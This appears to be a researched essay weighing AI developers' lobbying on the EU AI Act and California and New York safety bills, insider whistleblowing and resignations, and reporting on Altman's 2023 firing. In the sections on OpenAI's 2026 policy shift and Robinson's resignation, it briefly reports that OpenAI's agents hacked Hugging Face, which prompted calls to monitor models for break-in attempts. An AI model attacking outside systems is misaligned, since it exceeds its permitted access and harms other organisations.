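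OpenAI had already asked the European Union for lighter rules. The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties, such as human oversight, on systems it classes as "high-risk". *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

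OpenAI's main request was that the EU's AI Act not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. This would have saved OpenAI a lot of work and left more of the responsibility with its customers, who usually know less about the model. OpenAI also wanted to scrap an amendment covering systems whose output people might mistake for human work, and to rely on labelling rules instead. It asked for exemptions for modest uses in hiring and education, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check, which would have saved money with little risk. It also wanted developers to be able to update a system for safety reasons without first waiting for a long official assessment, which would have helped both the company and the public.

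The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. For the most powerful models, it set a shorter list of requirements, including risk assessments. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused when lawmakers proposed making them the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments, which drew on its experience of releasing systems like GPT-3 safely, and that it supported the EU's goals.

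The paper contradicts Altman's testimony less than it seems to. OpenAI wrote it eight months earlier, before releasing ChatGPT, and Altman told the senators that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems. Someone can support licensing those systems and still think it silly to class GPT-3 as dangerous. Altman's remarks to reporters in London later that May are harder to excuse. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat, but such a threat puts pressure on lawmakers and gives them no information about how to make a rule safer or more workable.

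His public message changed too. Fortune (2025) called his May 2025 Senate testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. He advised senators to keep doing what had worked for American technology and "not make a silly mistake". AI had become more capable in those two years, so the danger he had described in 2023 had not gone away, and the change in Washington's mood explains his change of emphasis better than a change in the danger does.

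### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, which did not require licenses but included some of the other measures Altman had asked for. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have to set up safety plans before training and assess the risks afterwards, subject to outside audits. A new state division would oversee them.

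OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. Its reasons were that:

- the federal government has the expertise to handle threats such as biological weapons, and states would compete with it for scarce specialists;
- a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China;
- engineers and companies might leave California;
- federal efforts, including voluntary commitments and several bills in Congress, were already under way.

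OpenAI requested no amendments. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener pointing out that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". If OpenAI objected to having any state law on the subject, no amendment could have resolved its objection.

The federal bills OpenAI supported instead are one test of the federal argument. Of the three named in its letter, one would have given the US AI Safety Institute formal backing from Congress, another would have widened access to research computing, and the third would have paid for AI education. None would have required OpenAI to test a model or submit to an audit. If OpenAI wanted the same duties in a federal law, it could have said so in the letter.

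People with no AI company to protect also disliked SB 1047. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a critical letter from Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, and OpenAI cited her opposition. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which did have money in AI startups, argued that the bill would hinder investment and create arbitrary obstacles. A reasonable person might therefore have opposed the bill, but OpenAI's failure to propose any binding alternative counts against the company.

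Anthropic's lobbying is more informative because the company went through the bill clause by clause. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would support SB 1047 if they made all its proposed changes. It said companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but that the field was too young for the state to prescribe methods. When Anthropic first applied its own safety policy to a product, it found many ambiguities in the policy. It wanted the law to require companies to publish a plan, punish them for lying about it, and hold them liable if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe.

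| Anthropic's request | Its reason | Likely effect | Result by August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow suits before any harm only over a missing or ignored plan, false statements, or an imminent catastrophe | The state might enforce the wrong practices | Saves money; probably raises risk | Partly met |
| Let courts consider the quality of the plan after a catastrophe | Rewards plans that work | Could cost Anthropic more; lowers risk | Met |
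| Abolish the new state division | It would lack experience and be unpredictable | Saves money; effect on risk depends on how competent the division would have been | Met, but another agency gained some of its powers |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Duplicates federal rules | Saves cloud companies money; may raise risk | Not met |
| Narrow whistleblower protections | Prevents leaks and spurious complaints | Saves trouble; probably raises risk | Not met |
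| Report incidents within 15 days instead of 72 hours | Short deadlines distract people handling an incident | Saves trouble; mixed effect on risk | Not met |

Five of these six requests would have reduced the burden on Anthropic or its partners. The exception, the request about courts, is good evidence that Anthropic wanted more than a weaker bill, since OpenAI offered nothing comparable. But Anthropic wanted liability to largely replace enforcement before harm occurs, and liability works badly for the disasters Anthropic says it fears most. A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost many times its value.

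The request about cloud customers is the most suspicious. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, rented out computing power, though Anthropic itself did not. Either Amazon's interest or Anthropic's stated wish to remove everything unrelated to developers' safety could explain the request. Anthropic also asked to drop a clause on uniform pricing.

On August 21, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It called the new version halfway between the original and its own proposal. Anthropic and its critics disagree about how fully the amendments met its requests. Critics count eight of nine as at least partly met and accuse Anthropic of understating its success, while Anthropic's letter lists three complaints that legislators had not addressed.

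Critics also noticed that Anthropic's August letter had only the name of the bill at the top, whereas its July letter had "Support if Amended" and OpenAI's letter had "Oppose". Anthropic could therefore tell worried employees that it favoured the bill and investors that it had never formally supported it. Still, no other major developer had written anything as helpful to the bill's supporters as Amodei's letter, and Anthropic would have annoyed fewer people by staying silent. Newsom later vetoed the bill.

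### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a much lighter bill based on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who report dangers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, let companies keep their assessments of models they use internally confidential, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which was about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

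Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three days after the last of these amendments. It said that it would prefer a federal law but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that without a legal requirement, competition might push companies to disclose less. By its own account, the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did, so complying would require little change from it.

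That would make the endorsement weak evidence if every developer had given one. But Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices, and it was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. It also asked for more than the bill contained: more detail about tests, power for regulators to update the rules, and attention to the risk that the threshold would miss some powerful models. On this last point, at least, Anthropic had moved towards stricter regulation, since in 2024 it had wanted a state agency to be able to raise SB 1047's threshold so that the law would cover fewer models.

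OpenAI's letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, argued that this would avoid duplication, that federal agencies can run classified tests that a state can't, and that Chinese companies would ignore state laws while American ones bore the cost of complying. In an accompanying post, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

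Lehane asked California to accept a company's signature on either document as sufficient, without proof that the company had done what it signed. Avoiding duplication would save money without making anyone less safe if the rules were equivalent. But OpenAI described its own federal agreement as one to evaluate abilities relevant to national security, which is useful but doesn't replace published safety plans or protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI's proposal would have cut its costs and weakened California's power to enforce its own law.

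Anthropic looks worse in the debate over New York's RAISE Act, another 2025 bill on frontier safety. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said that large fines for minor technical violations posed "a real risk to smaller companies". Clark may have had a fair point about disproportionate fines, but the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models, so the fines would have fallen on Anthropic and its largest competitors. Alex Bores, who sponsored the act, replied that Clark was repeating a falsehood spread by lobbyists. Bores also defended the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which he said matched the rule for cyberattacks on financial firms.

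### Political spending

Company leaders also paid to influence who would write the next laws. Federal Election Commission filings for 2025 show that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one national AI policy instead of separate state laws. Andreessen Horowitz was its other main backer. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards and opposes cancelling state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. That figure comes from Anthropic, because groups of this kind don't have to name their donors.

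Leading the Future chose Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored a safety bill, as its first target, and a committee allied with Public First Action spent money to support him. This makes the two sides' aims fairly clear. A campaign against the sponsor of a safety bill warns other legislators not to write one, regardless of what it contains.

Neither side sacrificed much. The Brockmans' two gifts came to less than 0.2% of his stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's gift was less than 0.1% of what it raised from investors the same month. Brockman says his giving serves the mission of benefiting humanity, and someone who thinks state laws will let China take the lead in AI could sincerely believe this. Because the money was his own, it is better evidence of his motives than of OpenAI's.

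### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

By July 2026 OpenAI was praising the laws it had once wanted to avoid. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) credited California, New York and Illinois with moving the country towards a common standard. On August 21, a month after disclosing that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

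These changes would make the public safer, because they address exactly what went wrong that summer. They would cost OpenAI less than they seem to, because it had already started paying for such monitoring. The request is still more informative than Altman's 2023 proposal, because it would amend an existing law and California could readily do what OpenAI asked.

Nair (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in September, including one on independent risk assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. A year earlier, legislators had removed audit requirements from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents. OpenAI may have learned from the attack, or it may have wanted to look responsible while the state's attorney general was investigating it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Hugging Face's chief executive had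 called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI made its own request.

### The suspicion that regulation shuts out rivals

Some critics think that AI companies talk about danger to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. At the 2023 Senate hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus had warned of rules that burden small companies and achieve little else. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that OpenAI's latest proposals could create a "moat" around established developers, though he added that the protections might be necessary anyway.

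If this were the aim, the companies should have wanted rules that reached small competitors. The proposals mostly did the opposite.

| Proposal | Who it covers | Treatment of smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2023 licensing plan | Efforts above a capability threshold | Altman wanted the pressure on OpenAI, Google and other leaders, not startups |
| SB 1047 | Models costing at least $100 million to train | Exempt |
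| SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Developers spending over $100 million on training | Exempt |

None of the three bills would have covered a startup with $20 million. The suspicion is more plausible for companies just above a threshold. If complying with SB 53 cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The rules could therefore protect the largest developers from the next largest, but hardly from new ones.

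The companies' lobbying doesn't fit the theory well either. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and tried to get around California's rules in 2025, though a company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors should have welcomed both. That year it also asked California to exempt small developers. The heads of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, who would gain as much as anyone from keeping newcomers out, have mostly dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction. And by Lehane's own argument, Chinese developers would ignore a state law, so such a law could not protect OpenAI from them.

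OpenAI's record up to 2025 better fits a different suspicion, that it called for regulation in general while resisting each binding rule lawmakers proposed. Its requests in 2026 break that pattern. Lehane now wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and he expects the opportunity to come in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives. The clause on state laws will probably be the most revealing. If OpenAI supports a federal bill that replaces California's rules with weaker ones, it will have cut its own costs and left the public worse off, even though it can truthfully say that it asked for regulation.

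## Whistleblower letters and resignations

Employees see the drafts, arguments and delays that a developer leaves out of its letters to legislators. Since 2024 many have spoken publicly, often when leaving the company. Their testimony is hard to weigh because people who speak out are rarely typical of a company's staff, and because for years OpenAI gave its staff a strong financial reason to say nothing.

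### OpenAI's exit terms

Piper (May 2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned). Willison (2024) quotes Piper's estimate that the equity was "likely worth millions of dollars".

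Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the clause and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have" in the statement, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. Piper then published documents bearing Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so he may still have been telling the truth. On May 23 OpenAI told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", and it released most of them from their promise not to disparage the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

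The reversal is weak evidence of motive, since a company that cared only about its reputation would also have dropped the terms once the public knew about them. The terms themselves are better evidence. Any AI company, however sincere, needs former staff to keep its trade secrets, but a ban on criticism protects the company's image and fits badly with a mission to benefit all of humanity. Still, many ordinary companies use non-disparagement clauses, and a lawyer could have drafted this one without anybody thinking about AI safety.

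The terms also made it a mistake to read much into the silence of people who had already left. Suppose that 40% of leavers with serious safety concerns would criticise the company publicly if they were free to, and that nobody else would. When someone leaves quietly, the likelihood ratio in favour of their having had no such concerns is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.40}\approx1.67.$$

If the threat to their equity cuts the 40% to 2%, the ratio becomes

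$$\frac{1}{1-0.02}\approx1.02.$$

A quiet departure is mildly reassuring in the first case but almost no evidence in the second. Before May 2024, outsiders had very little evidence that most of OpenAI's former employees were content.

Speaking out, on the other hand, put a lot of money at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He told the *New York Times* that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose it. He kept it because OpenAI later gave way, but he could not have known that would happen. Few people would risk that much money over a grudge, so his refusal is good evidence that he believed what he said. It doesn't show that he was right about OpenAI, and it shows even less about what OpenAI's leaders wanted.

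### What insiders saw and what they inferred

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies for:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no financial retaliation for it;
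- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- freedom for staff to discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They also wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Outsiders could already infer this, and it isn't testimony that any particular leader had given in to those incentives. One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing specific to warn about at his current or former employers. The anonymous signatures are more revealing than the argument, because OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to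 vested equity twelve days earlier and still none of its current employees would sign by name.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to rewards for reporting violations, and required the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to the authorities. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. This complaint requires less trust in the people making it than the open letter does, because a regulator can read the contracts. It is also more serious. A company can defend limits on public criticism as a way to protect its secrets, but that defence is weaker for limits on reports to regulators, who routinely handle confidential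 information.

Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, opposing the plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Like most insiders' statements, the brief mixes what the former employees saw with how they interpreted it. The same is true of Jan Leike's resignation statement, reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024); Kokotajlo's interview with Fortune (2024); and an anonymous employee's remarks to the *Washington Post*, which The Verge (2024) repeated.

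| Source | What they saw | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | His team sometimes struggled to get computing power | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Anonymous employee, July 2024 | Colleagues planned a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release | "We basically failed at the process" |
| Kokotajlo, August 2024 | The number of people working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to about 16; communications and lobbying staff gained influence over what researchers could publish | Many left because they thought OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it |
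| Former employees, April 2025 | Leaders told staff that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission | Ending that control would betray the mission |

The observations are fairly reliable, especially where several people report similar things, but the inferences about motives are less so. For example, a team that honestly expected its model to pass might also have planned the party early. Kokotajlo also told Fortune that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left.

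The assurance that leaders gave staff about the nonprofit is the most direct evidence about motive. People joined OpenAI, and presumably turned down other jobs, partly because of it. In December 2024, management proposed to abandon it. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, went further and said that OpenAI's leaders had used its Charter as a smokescreen to attract idealistic staff. But Markov worked for Anthropic by then, and the facts in the brief are as consistent with a sincere change of mind as with deception.

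### The resignations of 2026

Public resignations became common in 2026 and spread beyond OpenAI. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February, for different reasons. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in a two-page, footnoted public letter that "the world is in peril".

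Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 attracted more attention than any of these. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he thought staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". His description of Anthropic restates the "better us" argument from the perspective of someone who no longer believed it.

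Coxon gave up money to leave. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he also stood to lose money if investors took his warning seriously. But his post had more than 115 million views within two days, and that attention helps him if he goes on explaining AI's dangers to the public, as he hopes to. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called his announcement "sanctimonious doomer posting". Still, someone who mainly wanted an audience could have waited two months and received the shares too.

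Coxon's accusation is a forecast that anyone outside the company could have made, not a report of misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected it to do so because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

What Coxon heard from colleagues is better evidence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately. If he is right, the companies' leaders are more frightened than they admit, the opposite of what one would expect if their warnings were advertising. His evidence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. In a *Time* interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that fear of leaks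 made candid discussion difficult at OpenAI and its executives' real views harder to make out. He also said that many more people at OpenAI than at Anthropic were there "just for money" or hadn't thought about the stakes, though he formed that comparison soon after leaving OpenAI for its competitor.

Neither company had responded when Huamani (2026) reported the resignation for the Associated Press two days later.

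David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is a different kind of evidence because he had watched the company's safety process closely. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and after three and a half years was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Unless it names those practices, the reply is weak evidence of its motives, because a careless company could say the same.

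Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow with the systems' abilities. His reasoning is sound, since a company can't learn from mistakes without making some. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example. He also criticised the optimistic belief behind the method that people will sort problems out as they appear. His account suggests that many people at OpenAI cared about the harm but underestimated it, and that their optimism was still dangerous.

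Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. No one has shown that the dismissals were connected to Robinson's resignation, and a company may have good reason to dismiss people who leak. But remaining staff can't easily tell whether OpenAI is punishing leaks or criticism, and some will keep quiet to be safe.

Some people leave without a complaint. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in 2026 as the company merged its safety work into its research division. According to The Next Web, the company's reasoning was that safety staff would influence a model from the start instead of checking it just before launch. Critics say a team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Either could be right, and the number of launches the team delays would be better evidence than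 the new organisation chart.

### People who stayed

The companies said little about Coxon, but two of his former colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he had written and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was "trying its best" but had no plan for controlling superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Marks as saying that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down", and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

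Critics suspect that such talk is hype, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. The suspicion is somewhat plausible when a company talks only about how capable its models are. It explains Hubinger's statement poorly, because he said that his employer doesn't yet know how to control what it is trying to build, which companies don't usually volunteer while they are preparing to sell shares to the public, as his was.

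Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, vouched for Hubinger, his former manager, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that Hubinger meant the 10% figure and had worked on these problems since long before there was money in them. Benton then joined METR, which evaluates AI systems independently. He described former colleagues as terrified and feeling trapped, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm themselves if they continued. Coxon saw something less deliberate, an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people kept their heads down and tried to make their own work safe.

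These accounts make it very likely that many of Anthropic's safety staff sincerely fear AI, and that they accept the "better us" argument or at least feel caught by it. The accounts are weaker evidence about the founders, who have far more money and power at stake. They also don't establish why frightened people stay. A safety researcher may earn a great deal, enjoy the work and like the team, and each of those is a motive to believe that staying does good.

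Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, admits that he reasoned this way himself. For years he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" to continue the work he loved. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he asked safety-minded staff to resign. He granted that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks, but argued that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and gives way when it conflicts with shipping the next model. He rejected the claim that each company must win because only it would behave morally. He also acknowledged that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders and competitors, so his case for leaving doesn't depend on them being greedy.

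Staff can also object without leaving. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so each signature is weaker evidence of strong conviction. But the letter is much better evidence of how widespread the worry is, because people who would never have quit over it also signed.

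### How many resignations are a lot?

People who resign in protest are mostly those who disagreed most with the company. Those who remain have salaries, unvested shares and friends there, and some stayed because they think it behaves well. An outsider will probably judge the company too harshly after hearing only from people who left, and too favorably after hearing only from current staff.

Company size matters as much as the number of complaints. In an invented example, a well-run AI company loses 0.2% of its staff each year to resignations that criticise its safety, because somebody in any large group will object to almost anything. A careless company loses 4%. Ten such resignations in a year would be the expected number at a well-run company with 5,000 staff or a careless one with 250.

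| | Company with 100 staff | Company with 5,000 staff | Safety team of 50 within the larger company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who resigned | 10% | 0.2% | 20% |
| Number expected if the company is well run | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Number expected if it is careless | 4 | 200 | 2 |

Ten critical resignations would be alarming at the small company but are to be expected at a well-run company of 5,000, even though they could still get a lot of press coverage. If all ten came from the 50 people who work on safety, they would be alarming at a company of any size, because those people know the most about the subject. Kokotajlo's count is the nearest real equivalent. By his figures, OpenAI lost almost half of its AGI safety staff, though some presumably left for ordinary reasons.

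Restrictions on speech also change the calculation. If only one critic in ten dares to speak publicly, ten public critics among 5,000 staff represent about a hundred critics, or 2% of the company, which is ten times the rate at a well-run company. Nobody knows what share of OpenAI's critics spoke publicly before May 2024.

The statements also influence one another, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent statements would be. Benton wrote his essay when he did because of Coxon's resignation, and Bengio quoted Coxon in his appeal. The size of the audience adds nothing to the evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, places Coxon's warning alongside at least four earlier ones since 2023, so the main change by September was that the public was more willing to listen.

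Several people who left OpenAI joined or founded other AI developers. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in 2024 and later joined Thinking Machines, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, another safety leader, also went there. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that Leike became co-leader of a safety team at Anthropic, which earlier leavers from OpenAI had founded.

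A person who criticises OpenAI and then joins its competitor stands to gain from the criticism. But someone who really thought OpenAI careless and still wanted to work on frontier models would naturally choose a company that seemed more careful. Moving from OpenAI to Anthropic is therefore decent evidence that someone preferred Anthropic, but poor evidence that they thought building frontier AI was wrong. Kokotajlo and Benton are more credible on that wider question because they left the frontier companies altogether.

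Bengio has a stake in his advice because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and he told his readers that it needed people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His advice may still be right, but it has a drawback he says little about. If the most worried staff all resigned, the companies would keep the people least inclined to object, and no one in Hubinger's position would be left to contradict the companies from inside.

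## Books and journalism on the 2023 firing of Sam Altman and on DeepMind

Employees usually describe only the part of a company they worked in, but a journalist can interview hundreds of them, compare their accounts with documents and work out the order of events. OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is a good test of how well this works, because Keach Hagey and Karen Hao both explained it in books published in May 2025, before several of the people involved had to describe it under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

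### The firing and return

OpenAI's board then had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. At noon on Friday, November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was firing him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman, who had lost the chairmanship, quit the same day (Fortune, 2023). The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

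Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. By the following Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined it. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that the new board would commission an independent investigation.

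### How Hagey and Hao explained it

Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, wrote *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman. The blog post *OpenAI Saga Part 4* says she conducted over 250 interviews, including with Altman. Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on about 300 interviews and on internal messages and documents. Hao was one of the few journalists to get inside OpenAI before it was famous, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, but Altman did not give her an interview for the book.

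| | Hagey, *The Optimist* | Hao, *Empire of AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | More than 250 | About 300 |
| Did Altman take part? | Yes | No |
| Sources on the firing | Insiders, mostly unnamed | Insiders, mostly unnamed, and internal messages |
| Why the board acted | A struggle over board seats, and a belief that Altman had misled directors | Similar distrust, plus fear of what he would do with AGI |
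| View of Altman's motives | A persuasive optimist whose habits cost him people's trust | One of a few people building an empire in the name of a mission |

Hagey traces the firing partly to OpenAI's Startup Fund. Futurism's *Trial by Fire* summarises her account, in which a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that something was wrong with the fund, and the board found out months later that Altman owned it. Altman said this was a temporary arrangement for tax reasons. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* quotes an interview in which Hagey also described "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board".

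Hao reports much of the same distrust but connects it more closely to AGI. In her account, Sutskever and Murati each told directors that they were uncomfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. She also makes the firing part of a larger argument. In NPR's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book Empire of AI* (2025), she compares AI companies to empires because they seize land for data centres and take other people's data for profit. That argument doesn't depend on whether Altman is sincere, since someone who believes in the mission can also build an empire. Her book is therefore less useful than Hagey's for judging Altman personally, but it better shows how a mission can help a company gather resources, whoever runs it.

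A popular theory in 2023 was that directors worried about AI safety had fired Altman for moving too fast. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the excerpt of Hagey's book that the *Journal* published in March 2025 and concluded that her reporting refuted this theory. But he complained that the excerpt opens at a dinner where the investor Peter Thiel warns Altman that "the safety people" will destroy OpenAI. Anyone who stopped reading there would believe the theory. His complaint is fair, though he had sided with the board from early on and so had reason to welcome Hagey's findings.

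### The books against the sworn evidence

On October 1, 2025, a lawyer for OpenAI showed Sutskever Hagey's excerpt and asked him whether specific sentences in it were true. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had never spoken to Hagey for it. Journalists' claims about what someone was thinking are rarely checked this directly.

| Claim in Hagey's account | Later testimony | Result |
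|---|---|---|
| Sutskever waited until the board's membership made it possible to replace Altman | Sutskever waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam" | Confirmed |
| Sutskever expected the staff to cheer | He expected them not to "feel strongly either way" | Corrected |
| Murati supplied much of the evidence | Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from her | Confirmed |
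| Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its launch | Toner said directors learned of it from social media | Confirmed |
| Altman wrongly said the legal department had let GPT-4 Turbo skip a safety review | Murati said he told her this and that it was incorrect | Confirmed by the person he told |
| Altman falsely told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | Altman would not concede that the board had fired him for lying | Open |

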